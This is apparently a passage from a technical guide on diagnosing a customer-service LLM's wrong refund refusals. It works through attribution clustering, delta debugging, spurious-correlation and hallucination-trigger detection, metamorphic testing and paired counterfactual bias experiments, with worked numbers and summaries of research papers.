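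Hedderich and colleagues also tested Spotlight on texts where they had planted the differences. When 80% of the doctors in one set and 50% in the other were men, the pattern-finding method they chose detected the change with 50 texts per set but not with ten. It missed a shift from 50% to 60%. It often found only part of a longer phrase, and it became less reliable as patterns became rarer. It may also miss changes that don't show up in particular words, such as a different order of arguments.

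To check for false alarms, the engineer can run Spotlight on two random sets of replies to the *same* version of the prompt. An imaginary section shows the noise in attributions in a similar way.

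## Grouping failures by what the model relied on

The shop's 120 wrong refusals look alike, because each is a polite letter denying a refund that the policy allows. They may still have different causes, which the mean attributions would hide. For example, the customer profile's mean of 0.40 could come from a moderate effect on every refusal or a large effect on half of them. Sorting the refusals by their attributions might produce three groups:

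| Mean attribution | Group A (60 refusals) | Group B (40) | Group C (20) | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role statement | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Policy text | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Worked examples | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Customer profile | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Customer message | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The engineer then reads some refusals from each group and finds that each group needs a different fix. The customers in group A all have several earlier refunds. In group B, the product resembles one in a worked example that ends in a refusal, and the assistant seems to copy that decision. In group C, the customer gives both an order date and a delivery date, and the policy doesn't specify which one starts the thirty days.

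Refusals with similar attributions can also have different causes. Group A might include some refusals caused by the customer's postcode, which is also in the profile. Splitting the profile into its parts would reveal this.

### Spectral relevance analysis

This way of grouping outputs comes from research on image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a procedure called spectral relevance analysis. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. One of the classifiers in the study recognized horses in photographs almost as well as a neural network did, but it had learned to rely on a copyright tag that appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse photographs.

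The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for each photograph, which gives every pixel an attribution. The researchers traced the output back through the model, which requires access to its internals.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the attributions in each cell, so that maps of different sizes become comparable.
3. Link each map to the *k* maps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of photographs.
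4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few links to other maps.
5. Inspect the photographs and maps in each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix *L* = *D* − *W*. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is 1 if maps *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal of *D* holds the number of links each map has. For any list of numbers *x*, with one number per map,

*x*ᵀ*Lx* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²,

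where the sum runs over all linked pairs. The sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number, which means that the number is constant within each separate group. The matrix therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes some of these eigenvalues small instead of zero. The researchers look for a sudden jump after the small eigenvalues to judge how many groups there are, and a standard clustering method then assigns each map to a group.

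The procedure found four groups of horse photographs. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the other two. The tag probably produced two groups because it was in different cells in upright and wide photographs. A single cause can thus appear as two groups if its position varies.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, or the neural network's relevance maps, they found only one well-connected group. The four groups therefore reflected how this classifier worked, not just differences between the photographs. The shop could use the same control by clustering the text of its requests. If that produced the same groups as clustering the attributions, the groups might only reflect the product type.

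The procedure also revealed that the neural network recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain strips that the software added to make photographs square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps by hand.

The procedure is simpler with prompt sections, because sections from a template already match across prompts. Each refusal becomes a list of five attributions, computed from reruns instead of relevance maps. But grouping requires running each version of a prompt several times. With twenty runs per version, the standard error of an attribution is at most 0.16, which is small enough to distinguish 0.70 from 0.10. With one run per version, every attribution is −1, 0 or 1, and the groups would mostly reflect chance.

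Small groups are hard to find this way. For 120 refusals, *k* would be about five. A group of five or fewer can't be separate, because each member needs five neighbors, at least one of them from outside the group.

Occasional failures can also look like a distinct type of failure, because a section's leave-one-out attribution can't be higher than the score for the whole prompt. If the assistant wrongly refuses a request in 10% of runs, no section can have an attribution above 0.10, whatever the cause, so such requests would cluster near zero. The engineer can avoid this by grouping frequent and occasional failures separately.

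### Comparing attributions as rankings

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) presents Global Attribution Mapping, which treats each output's attributions as a weighted ranking of features. The method first divides each output's absolute attributions by their total, so each feature has a share. It then measures the distance between every two rankings and picks *K* outputs, called medoids, to represent *K* groups. It assigns each output to the group of its nearest medoid, then replaces each medoid with the member that has the smallest total distance to the rest of its group. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. This is convenient for an engineer because each medoid is a real output they can read.

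In a test on artificial data, half of 2,000 cases depended on one feature and half on another. The method sorted them into groups of 953 and 1,047, and gave the right feature at least 93% of the attribution in each. When the intended split was 75% to 25%, it found a split of 72% to 28%.

For prompt sections, it seems better to keep the signs of the attributions. The policy text might have an attribution of +0.4 in one refusal, where it contributed to the mistake, and −0.4 in another, where it made the mistake less likely. Global Attribution Mapping treats these two attributions as the same.

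One of its two distance measures can also give strange results. It looks for pairs of sections that are in opposite orders in the two rankings, and adds a penalty for each:

distance = Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ,

where *w*ᵢ is section *i*'s share in one ranking multiplied by its share in the other. Here are two invented comparisons:

| | Shares in one refusal (profile, message, policy) | Shares in another | Distance |
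|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 40%, 35%, 25% | 35%, 40%, 25% | 0.0196 |
| Opposite | 70%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.0105 |

The two nearly identical refusals are almost twice as far apart as the two opposite ones. Random error can easily swap the ranks of two sections with similar attributions, so it could greatly change the groups. The other measure, which uses squared differences in rank, puts these two comparisons in the right order (0.28 and 0.56). Straight-line distance separates them much more clearly (0.07 and 0.85) and also works with signed attributions.

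The groups can also depend on the attribution method. Ibrahim and colleagues got groups of 610 and 1,390 when they used integrated gradients on the evenly split data, and they report that group sizes varied greatly with the choice of blank input. The choice of edit plays a similar role for prompts, so the groups, like the means, need to be checked with a second edit.

Groups can also repeat what the outputs already show. On a dataset of iris flowers, the three groups matched the three predicted species with one exception. If the shop clustered refusals and grants together, it might get only a group of refusals and a group of grants.

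To choose the number of groups, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score, the average over all outputs of

(*b* − *a*) / the larger of *a* and *b*,

where *a* is an output's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. This score requires at least two groups, so it can't show that there is really only one. A useful check is to compute the attributions twice from separate runs, cluster each set and see whether the same refusals end up together. Even then, a smooth spread of attributions could be cut in the same place both times. Plotting the profile's attributions would show whether they form two peaks or one.

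### Choosing a few outputs to read

Reading 120 refusals takes a long time, so engineers often want a small selection. Along with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced submodular pick, which chooses outputs that are representative but not redundant. The method first gives each feature an overall importance based on its absolute attributions. A selection's coverage is the total importance of the features that matter in at least one selected output. The method repeatedly adds the output that increases coverage most, up to a limit the engineer sets, such as five outputs.

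*Submodular* means that an output adds less when the selection already covers some of its features. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes a test in which people tried to pick the better of two classifiers, one of them trained on biased data. With randomly chosen examples, 75% picked correctly, and more did when submodular pick chose the examples. A drawback the survey also notes is that the method needs a LIME explanation for every output before it can choose any.

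Submodular pick needs a small change to work with prompt sections. Attributions from reruns are almost never exactly zero, so the first output picked would cover all five sections and later outputs would add nothing. The engineer could count a section as covered only if its attribution is at least 0.3. In the shop's batch, the summed attributions are 48 for the profile, 36 for the message, 24 for the examples and 12 for the policy. A typical refusal from group B covers the examples and the message, which total 60, so the method picks it first. It then picks one from group A, which adds 48, and one from group C, which adds 12.

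The selection doesn't show that group A has three times as many refusals as group C. Ibrahim and colleagues point out this limitation, and their own method reports the size of each group.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) chooses explanations by how well they predict. Each explanation is itself a small model, such as the formula from a surrogate regression. A formula covers a case if its error there is below a set limit. One version repeatedly adds the formula that covers the most cases not yet covered, which guarantees at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of formulas. Another version gives equal weight to coverage and average error.

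The researchers tested the method on twelve datasets. In the examples they highlight, five formulas predicted the original model's outputs about as well as all 500, or better. The method also matched or outperformed submodular pick. For some datasets, however, a single formula for all the data had a lower average error on new cases than the full set of explanations. In one of these datasets, that formula was within the error limit for only about 60% of cases, so it was worse at describing many individual cases.

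If the engineer has already fitted a surrogate regression to each wrong refusal, the shop could use this method without calling the assistant again. The engineer can test the formula from one refusal on the masked runs of another. If it predicts the refusal rates accurately, the assistant reacts to missing sections similarly in both cases. Three formulas might cover 108 of the 120 refusals. The engineer could then read the other 12 individually, much as Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest treating cases that no selected formula explains as possible outliers.

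With any of these methods, it helps to read a few random members of each group as well as the most typical ones, because the typical ones can make a group look more uniform than it is.

### Comparing failures with successes

Like mean attributions, patterns shared by a group of failures need to be checked against the successes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests fail, and the customer profile has the highest attribution in 80 of the 100 failures and 720 of the 900 successes. That is 80% of each group, so the profile's rank provides no information about failure. The failure rate is 10% whether the profile ranks first (80/800) or not (20/200).

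If the profile ranked first in only 180 successes, the failure rate would be 80/260 (31%) when it ranked first and 20/740 (3%) when it didn't. To make the same comparison for clusters, the engineer can assign each success to the nearest cluster and calculate each cluster's failure rate.

The most informative successes to compare with the wrong refusals are requests where a refund was also the right decision and the assistant granted it. Because the assistant made opposite decisions in the two sets, the engineer should score both by the probability of a *refusal*, so that a positive attribution always means the section makes a refusal more likely.

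The two sets should also be similar in difficulty. In the next example, the profile ranks first in 80% of hard requests and 20% of easy ones, regardless of whether the assistant gets them right:

| | Failures | Profile first | Successes | Profile first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests | 80 | 64 (80%) | 120 | 96 (80%) |
| Easy requests | 20 | 4 (20%) | 780 | 156 (20%) |
| All requests | 100 | 68 (68%) | 900 | 252 (28%) |

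The overall gap of 40 percentage points comes entirely from the difficulty of the requests. The assistant fails more often on hard requests, and the profile also ranks first more often on them.

To remove this effect, the engineer can match each failure with one or more successes of similar difficulty. The measure of difficulty shouldn't be based on the assistant's own mistakes, because then every failure would count as hard. Better options are the number of policy rules that apply or how often human clerks disagree about the request. The engineer also has to avoid matching on the suspected cause. If that cause is earlier refunds, matching on the number of them could hide their effect.

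### What flagged outputs leave out

Companies often study only the outputs that someone has complained about or flagged, which may not be typical of all failures. Suppose that customers with several earlier refunds know how to appeal, and 60% of them do so after a wrong refusal, compared with 15% of other customers. The engineer would then see 36 refusals from group A, 6 from group B and 3 from group C. Group A would make up 80% of the complaints but only half of the wrong refusals. Wrongly granted refunds would hardly ever appear, because few customers would report them.

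Flagging can even create relationships that don't exist in the full batch. Suppose staff review a request if the customer has a long profile or writes an angry message. Each is true of 10% of requests, and the two are unrelated. Of 1,000 requests, 90 have only a long profile, 90 have only an angry message and 10 have both. Among the 190 reviewed requests, only 10% of those with a long profile have an angry message, but all of those with a short profile do. An engineer who saw only these requests might conclude that customers with short profiles are unusually angry.

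The simplest remedy is to grade a random sample of all outputs. If the shop knows how likely each kind of failure is to be flagged, it can also weight the flagged ones. Each complaint from group A would count as 1/0.60 refusals and each of the others as 1/0.15, which recovers the original 60, 40 and 20. Weighting can't recover a kind of failure that nobody flags.

### Delta debugging

For more than 25 years, programmers have used delta debugging to find the part of an input that makes a program fail. It compares an input that works with one that doesn't and repeatedly narrows the difference. Suppose the assistant refuses the kettle customer but grants a similar customer's request, and the two prompts differ in 16 lines. The engineer copies eight of the kettle customer's lines into the other prompt. If the assistant now refuses, at least one of those eight lines matters. If not, the engineer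 tries the other eight. If a single line is responsible, four rounds of halving will find it. If the failure needs lines from both halves, the method tests smaller pieces in combination.

*Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) adapts this technique at Amazon Web Services. They put a unique marker around each sentence or paragraph of the prompt and ask the model to cite the markers in its reasoning, so they can start from the cited passages instead of the whole prompt.

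For failures that happen every time, the researchers split the cited passages in half and then into smaller parts, and test each part several times. To test a part, they write the beginning of the model's reply themselves, citing only the passages in that part, and let the model finish it. They leave the other passages in place. A part counts as causing the failure only if enough of its runs fail.

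They used this method on a service that checks contracts against data entered by staff. The service kept reporting that identical account numbers were different. Its input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model cited 21. After 28 runs, only three remained: an instruction that 12-digit account numbers "should strictly match", the account number in the contract, and the account number in the data. The instruction didn't allow for hyphens. Only the instruction needed changing, but the failure couldn't occur without the other two passages. A person or another tool still has to decide which part of such a set to fix.

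Some failures happen in only some runs of the same prompt. For these, Zhu and colleagues give each passage *s* a suspiciousness score:

score(*s*) = share of failing runs that cite *s* − share of passing runs that cite *s*.

This is the same comparison between failures and successes as before, but it also matches perfectly on difficulty because every run has the same prompt. The contract service sometimes extracted the wrong spending commitments, and ten runs on one input gave three different answers. The scores pointed to an instruction that told the model to look in the main contract or its amendments but didn't specify which took priority. After the researchers added a rule that amendments take priority, all ten runs were correct. That is encouraging, although ten correct runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

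The researchers didn't have the right answers for all of their tests, so they treated the most common answer as correct. This is risky because the most common answer can be wrong. In one illustration, the model answers "yes" to a question about software accounts in seven runs and "no" in three. "Yes" is therefore scored as correct, although elsewhere the paper gives "no" as the right answer to the same question. Reversing the labels would reverse the sign of every score, so the passages that seemed most suspicious would look the most helpful. The kettle case has the same problem, since the assistant wrongly refuses in 18 of 20 runs.

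Relying on cited passages is another weakness. Zhu and colleagues tested whether citations were accurate by asking eleven models about invented families. Removing the cited passages lowered accuracy to 5% or less for ten of the models. But the models could only have learned about these families from the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether a model would cite an influence it had no good reason to use. Macar and colleagues found that a hint can affect a model's reasoning without appearing in it. If the assistant holds earlier refunds against customers but never cites them, delta debugging that starts from the cited passages would discard the real cause immediately. Copying or deleting lines of the prompt itself avoids this problem.

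Delta debugging explains one failure at a time, so for a large batch the engineer could use it on a typical refusal from each group and then check whether the same edit corrects the other refusals in that group.

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) looks for recurring failures without using attributions to form the groups. A language model sorts similar problems into clusters, compares wrong solutions with correct ones, and describes possible failure modes. The method then introduces each failure mode into problems the model solved and removes it from problems it failed. Shapley values estimate how much each mode affects accuracy. These edits can expose a failure mode that sounds plausible but has no effect. However, the method can't find a cause that the language model didn't list.

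### Do failures form natural groups?

Much of the evidence that failures fall into natural groups comes from image classifiers and artificial data with known groups. Tan and colleagues' April 2026 study of benchmark failures is the main evidence that language-model failures may be harder to group.

They compared the first wrong token with an alternative, which they accepted only if substituting it put the model back on a correct path. The preference for the wrong token also had to be strong enough to be meaningful. Most failures didn't meet these conditions:

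| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a clean pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents) | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% |

The most common obstacle on IFEval and GAIA2 was the lack of a suitable alternative, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures. The remaining failures are those that changing a single token can repair, so mistakes that build up over many steps are probably underrepresented.

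The shop doesn't have this problem, because "refuse" and "grant" are a natural pair for every request. For open-ended tasks, an engineer can score whether the whole output passes or fails, which also covers failures without a clean pair. But a pass/fail score stays the same when an edit replaces one mistake with another.

Tan and colleagues also grouped failures using attribution graphs, which trace influence through the layers of the model. They clustered 23 failures by how quickly the preference for the wrong token grew from layer to layer, and got groups of 13, 3 and 7. They then clustered the same failures by where the influence came from, such as the earlier text or the marker at the start of the input. The two groupings agreed about as much as chance would predict, with an adjusted Rand index of −0.004, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the level expected by chance. They conclude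 that no single way of clustering captures how the failures differ.

This is limited evidence against clustering *prompt* attributions. The 23 failures were those that input attributions had failed to explain, so the cases best suited to grouping by prompt section had already been excluded. Two groupings can also disagree when both describe something real, as they would if customers were grouped by age and then by city. Finally, 23 failures from three benchmarks is a small sample, and one group has only three members.

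The study also differs from the shop's situation in other ways. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers mostly worked with models under 8 billion parameters. The failures they clustered came from a model with only 0.6 billion, and a larger model may make different mistakes. The benchmark prompts covered many unrelated tasks, whereas the shop's prompts share a template, a policy and a set of worked examples. Recurring failures seem more likely in the shop's outputs, because one flawed clause in a shared template can cause the same failure hundreds of times.

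The study doesn't suggest that poor attributions caused the lack of clear groups. In a test on 60 failures, masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token. Attributions can evidently identify text that matters in each failure even when the failures don't fall into a few clear types.

People may also disagree about the types. Two annotators sorted the failures by whether the model had given too little weight to relevant text, too much to irrelevant text, or both. At first, they agreed on only 39% of the IFEval cases and 58% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 83% of a set of 24 EvalPlus cases. Two people at the shop should therefore label a sample of refusals separately before anyone gives a group a name such as "misread deadline".

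Grouping failures by attributions from reruns is therefore a reasonable way to decide which ones to read together, but the groups are weak evidence of a shared cause. If the groups change when the engineer uses new runs or a different edit, it is better to drop them and compare each section's attributions between failures and matched successes. That comparison doesn't require the failures to fall into separate types, and it can still detect a section that has slightly more influence across all the failures.

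## Testing whether a recurring dependence is spurious

An attribution shows that the assistant uses part of its prompt. Whether that use is spurious depends on the task, and rerunning the assistant cannot settle it. Suppose the customer profile lists the purchase date and the customer's nationality. The shop allows refunds for thirty days, so the assistant has to look at the purchase date, but it has no legitimate use for nationality. Deleting either line might lower the probability of a refusal by 0.40. The two attributions would then be identical, even though only the use of nationality is discriminatory.

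### Deciding what the assistant may use

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the answer and an input feature that isn't relevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut if it relies on spurious features instead of relevant ones. Spurious correlations can come from the world or from data collection. Water birds usually appear in front of water because they live there, whereas a photographer's signature might appear mostly on pictures of water birds by accident.

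Testing on new data doesn't always show whether a dependence is spurious. New pictures from other photographers would expose a model that relies on the signature, but they might not expose one that relies on the water, because water would remain a good clue in most new collections.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers and found that the most common criterion was performance on new data (44%), followed by relevance to the task (36%). They conclude that the label "spurious" usually reflects what a developer or user wants from the model and rarely describes a property of the data.

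For the shop, a practical criterion is whether the *correct* decision would change if only this feature changed. The engineer can take most of the answers from the refund policy:

| Change to the profile | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|
| Purchase date from 12 to 45 days ago | Yes |
| Purchase date from 5 to 12 days ago | No |
| Nationality from French to Brazilian | No |
| Earlier refunds from zero to three | The policy doesn't say |

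The first two rows concern the same line of the profile. The assistant is supposed to read that line, but it misuses the information if it refuses more often at 12 days than at 5, so a list of permitted lines would be too crude. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide the last row. It is best to fill in the table before computing attributions, because people can justify almost any dependence once they have seen it.

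### Comparing datasets and replacing words

Early attempts to separate legitimate from spurious dependences automatically used classifiers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, studied classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the important words. They averaged each word's attention score, a measure taken from inside the model, over many reviews and took the logarithm. Rare words can get high averages by accident, so they subtracted a penalty of λ / log(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of times the word appears.
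2. Compare two datasets for the same task. They rescaled the importance scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. "Good" is important in reviews of anything, but "Spielberg" is important only in movie reviews, which makes it a suspect.
3. Replace each suspect with near-synonyms and measure the change in accuracy. If the classifier relies on a word's meaning, a synonym should work about as well. In a complaint about a container that let bread go stale, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

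With natural logarithms and λ = 4, a word that appears once loses 5.8 points and a word that appears 1,000 times loses 0.6. Wang and colleagues say their method is not very sensitive to λ, but the top 50 words with λ = 4 and with λ = 10 overlapped by only 56%.

Three people then judged each suspect. They saw sample sentences containing the word and answered the question "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". The researchers counted a word as a true shortcut if the answer was no. These are the shares of the top 50 words that the judges confirmed:

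| Reviews of | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen list consisted largely of words such as "utensils" and brand names such as "Cuisinart", which are easy to recognize as irrelevant to sentiment. About two thirds of the final movie list were false alarms. A word is spurious only if it is neutral and the classifier relies on it. The judges assessed only neutrality, so the evidence of reliance has to come from the attention scores and the replacements.

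Step 2 wrongly flags words that are legitimate in only one domain. "Delicious" is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive, but it rarely appears in movie reviews, so its importance differs between the datasets as much as the importance of "Spielberg" does. "Ambitious" has the same problem in the other direction. Step 3 removes such words, since a classifier that handles "delicious" correctly should also handle "tasty" correctly.

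The opposite mistake, classifying a spurious dependence as genuine, is more worrying for the shop. If the assistant held nationality against customers in requests about both kettles and clothes, nationality would be equally important in both sets, and step 2 would classify it as genuine. Step 3 has a similar weakness, because synonyms can reveal reliance on a particular word but not on an illegitimate idea. Modern language models treat "French" and "from France" as equivalent, so an assistant that discriminates by nationality would probably do so under either wording. Its decisions would then stay the same, and step 3 would also classify nationality as genuine.

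*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares a word's nearest neighbors in the model's internal representation before and after training on the task, which requires no second dataset. "Spielberg" moved from near "Spiegel" and "Rosenberg" to near "exquisite" and "remarkable". Judges confirmed 53% of the method's top 50 words for movie reviews as spurious, compared with 32% for the three-step method. But the confirmed words included "not", which often determines whether a review is favorable. Judging words one at a time is much less useful than asking how a change in the input should change the answer.

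### Finding a trigger that works in new prompts

Subsequence Association Tracing, which Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, applies to generated text. It looks for the part of a prompt that triggers a particular hallucination, meaning a statement that contradicts the facts or the prompt. The trigger is a subsequence: some of the prompt's tokens in their original order, but not necessarily next to one another. For a trigger *s* and a hallucinated phrase *h*, the strength of the association is

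Ψ(*h*, *s*) = log [ *P*(output contains *h* | input contains *s*) / *P*(output contains *h*) ].

If a model names the wrong singer in 20% of all replies and in 60% of replies to prompts that contain the trigger, Ψ is log 3, or about 1.1. A value of zero means the trigger makes no difference.

Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so the method estimates these probabilities from varied rewrites of one prompt:

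1. Make 512 rewrites. In each, replace a random selection of tokens with others that have similar embeddings, such as "died" or "married" for "born".
2. Run the model on the rewrites and record which outputs contain the hallucination.
3. Compute Ψ for every single token and keep the best 20.
4. Extend each of these by one more token, compute Ψ again, and keep the best 20 of the results. Repeat until the trigger reaches the maximum length or stops improving.

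Keeping 20 candidates at each round makes this a beam search, which can find tokens that matter only in combination if at least one of them looks promising early on. Long triggers are harder to measure. If each token survived in half of the rewrites, only about 16 of the 512 would contain all of a five-token trigger, and the search would be choosing the highest of many noisy estimates.

Sun and colleagues therefore tested the triggers in new contexts. They kept the trigger, filled the rest of the prompt in four ways, and counted how often the same hallucination came back. An older language model filled the gaps in one version and random tokens did so in another. In the other two, a GPT model either filled the gaps or wrote new text around the trigger. With triggers half as long as the original prompt, the average reproduction rates over seven sets of prompts were:

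| Method | Llama-70B | Olmo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequence Association Tracing | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Best baseline | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| LIME | 15.9% | 19.1% |

The best baseline used attention scores on Llama-70B and a gradient form of SHAP on Olmo-7B.

The comparison favors the new method because its search optimizes almost the same quantity that the test measures. For one hallucination, the denominator of Ψ is the same for every trigger, so ranking triggers by Ψ is the same as ranking them by the numerator, the reproduction rate. The search and the test differ only in how they fill in the rest of the prompt. The baselines rank tokens by their effect in the original prompt, so their low scores don't show that they explain the original output badly. The result does show that many triggers keep working when most of the surrounding text changes, which ordinary attribution never tests.

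In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarize a scientific paper given only its web address. The model described a different, much more famous paper about a training method called Adam. Fragments of the address triggered this response, and the model still mentioned Adam when the rest of the prompt was a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

Such associations often come from the training data. Olmo-7B's training text is public, so it can be searched for documents that contain a trigger. The share of these documents that also contained the hallucinated phrase had a correlation of 0.72 with the reproduction rate.

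The shop could adapt the method to lines instead of tokens. The engineer would replace random lines of the prompt with lines from other customers' prompts, find the combination most strongly associated with refusals, and insert it into new requests. The researchers changed only the user's query, not the system prompt, but the shop would also have to vary the profile and worked examples.

As with anchors, the engineer would also need a baseline, because even a meaningless trigger will appear to reproduce refusals at the assistant's ordinary refusal rate. A similar effect may explain why every method reached at least 50% on one of the seven sets, which concerned numerical questions.

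A trigger can be reproducible without being spurious. For example, the line "Purchased 45 days ago" should produce a refusal in nearly every new prompt. Sun and colleagues could skip checking whether a trigger was spurious because they started from statements already known to be false, but even in that case, a trigger can include text that the model was right to use.

### Editing the most influential words

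Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for cases where nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should either leave the output the same or change it predictably, then checks whether it does. For the shop, each row of the table of permitted changes gives such a test, except the row that the policy doesn't cover.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used attributions to choose what to change. They tested four small models on movie reviews, news categories and reports from software projects:

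1. Compute an attribution for each word. Occlusion, which is leave-one-out with a blank token in place of the word, worked best of the three methods they compared.
2. Have a language model edit the text. It either removes or weakens the most influential word, for example by changing "superb" to "good", or inserts a distracting word taken from examples that the classifier got wrong.
3. Check that the meaning is the same. A second model estimates the probability that the original implies the edited text and the probability that the edited text implies the original. The lower of the two has to exceed 0.08.
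4. Check that the text still reads naturally, using a third model's measure of how surprising it is.
5. Record a verified failure if the edit passes both checks and the classifier's answer changes.

Deleting the most influential word from movie reviews changed one classifier's answer in 17.6% of cases. After the checks, the rate fell to 1.7%, so about nine in ten of these apparent failures came from edits that changed the meaning or produced awkward text.

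Overall, the method found 2.30 times as many verified failures as heuristic edits such as deleting a word or adding one at the start. The average verified failure rate was 3.70% for the guided edits and 1.61% for the three heuristic ones.

Attribution seems to account for little of the improvement. The verified failure rate was 4.63% when the language model weakened the most influential word and 3.91% when it weakened a random word. For inserted words, attribution made no significant difference (2.76% and 2.67%). Most of the improvement came from having a language model rewrite the sentence instead of deleting or inserting words mechanically. An engineer who can test many edits may therefore find nearly as many failures without attribution, although attribution still helps to explain them.

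People recruited online judged 383 pairs of original and edited texts. They judged that 94.7% of the edits that passed the check on meaning kept the correct label, and that 76.0% of the edits that passed the check on naturalness read fluently. Agreement between the judges was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The threshold of 0.08 is very low, so an edit that changes the correct label can pass both checks. This may have happened in at least one of the paper's own examples, which changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A classifier that switched from positive to negative after this edit would arguably be right. The shop can avoid this problem by editing structured fields, where the policy determines the correct decision.

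Some of the failures look like shortcuts. A news classifier put a headline about European stocks in a different category when an edit removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency. Another classifier stopped labeling a report as a software fault when the word "bug" was gone, even though the text still described an error.

The largest model in the study had about 0.5 billion parameters, and Chen and Besenk trained each model for a single classification task, which encourages it to rely on a few words that predict the label. A general-purpose assistant that reads a policy may fail in other ways, and the study doesn't show how many failures the method would find in such an assistant.

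### A confirming experiment

By this point the engineer suspects a specific dependence, such as the assistant refusing more Brazilian customers than French ones. The best test is to change only the customer's nationality and see whether the refusal rate changes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran many experiments of this kind on seven language models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants from the majority religion. For one pair with identical finances, it cited the applicant's debts in rejecting one version but found the same debts acceptable in the other.

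For the refund assistant, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 new requests that deserve a refund. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise used only 30 inputs per task to think of possible biases and between 766 and 2,500 to test each one.
2. Make two versions of each request that differ only in nationality.
3. Make a control version with an edit that shouldn't matter, such as "Citizen of France" instead of "Nationality: French".
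4. Make a fourth version in which the purchase date moves from 12 to 45 days ago.
5. Run every version once and record the decisions.

The fourth version checks that the experiment can detect an effect. The assistant should now refuse almost all of these requests. If it doesn't, it isn't reading the date properly, and the engineer has found a different fault.

To compare the two nationalities, the engineer needs only the pairs with different decisions. Suppose the assistant refuses only the Brazilian version in 60 pairs and only the French version in 20. The refusal rate is then four points higher for Brazilian customers. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, gives

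(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20.

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. If the engineer tests several suspicions, they have to adjust the threshold for the number of tests, as before. Random variation in the assistant's decisions doesn't invalidate the test, because it is equally likely to produce a difference in either direction.

The control edit shows how many decisions change because of wording or chance. If rewording the line changes 45 decisions, 24 in one direction and 21 in the other, then many of the 80 differences between nationalities probably have the same causes, but the imbalance of 40 doesn't. The control is also useful when an effect has no consistent direction. For example, nationality might make refusals more likely for some products and less likely for others, with 40 differences each way. McNemar's statistic would then be zero, but the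 80 changed decisions would still be well above the control's 45.

A well-chosen control can also show which part of a feature matters. One of the models in the hiring study favored applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Arcuschin and colleagues then compared Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2.0. A general preference for people who speak several languages would have produced similar effects for all four. The results suggest that the models respond to ethnic or cultural background, but are tentative because the samples were small and Mandarin had a large effect on one model and little on the others.

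The edits need checking. A quality check in the same study rejected 42% of the candidate features because the language model that wrote the edits had changed something else too. Even acceptable edits can give different results. One test of gender, run three times with separately generated edits, measured effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. Nationality is a single field in the shop's template, so a program can change it without altering anything else, but the engineer still has to decide whether to change the customer's name to match. Changing only the field measures the effect of that field, while changing both measures how the assistant treats customers who seem to come from another country.

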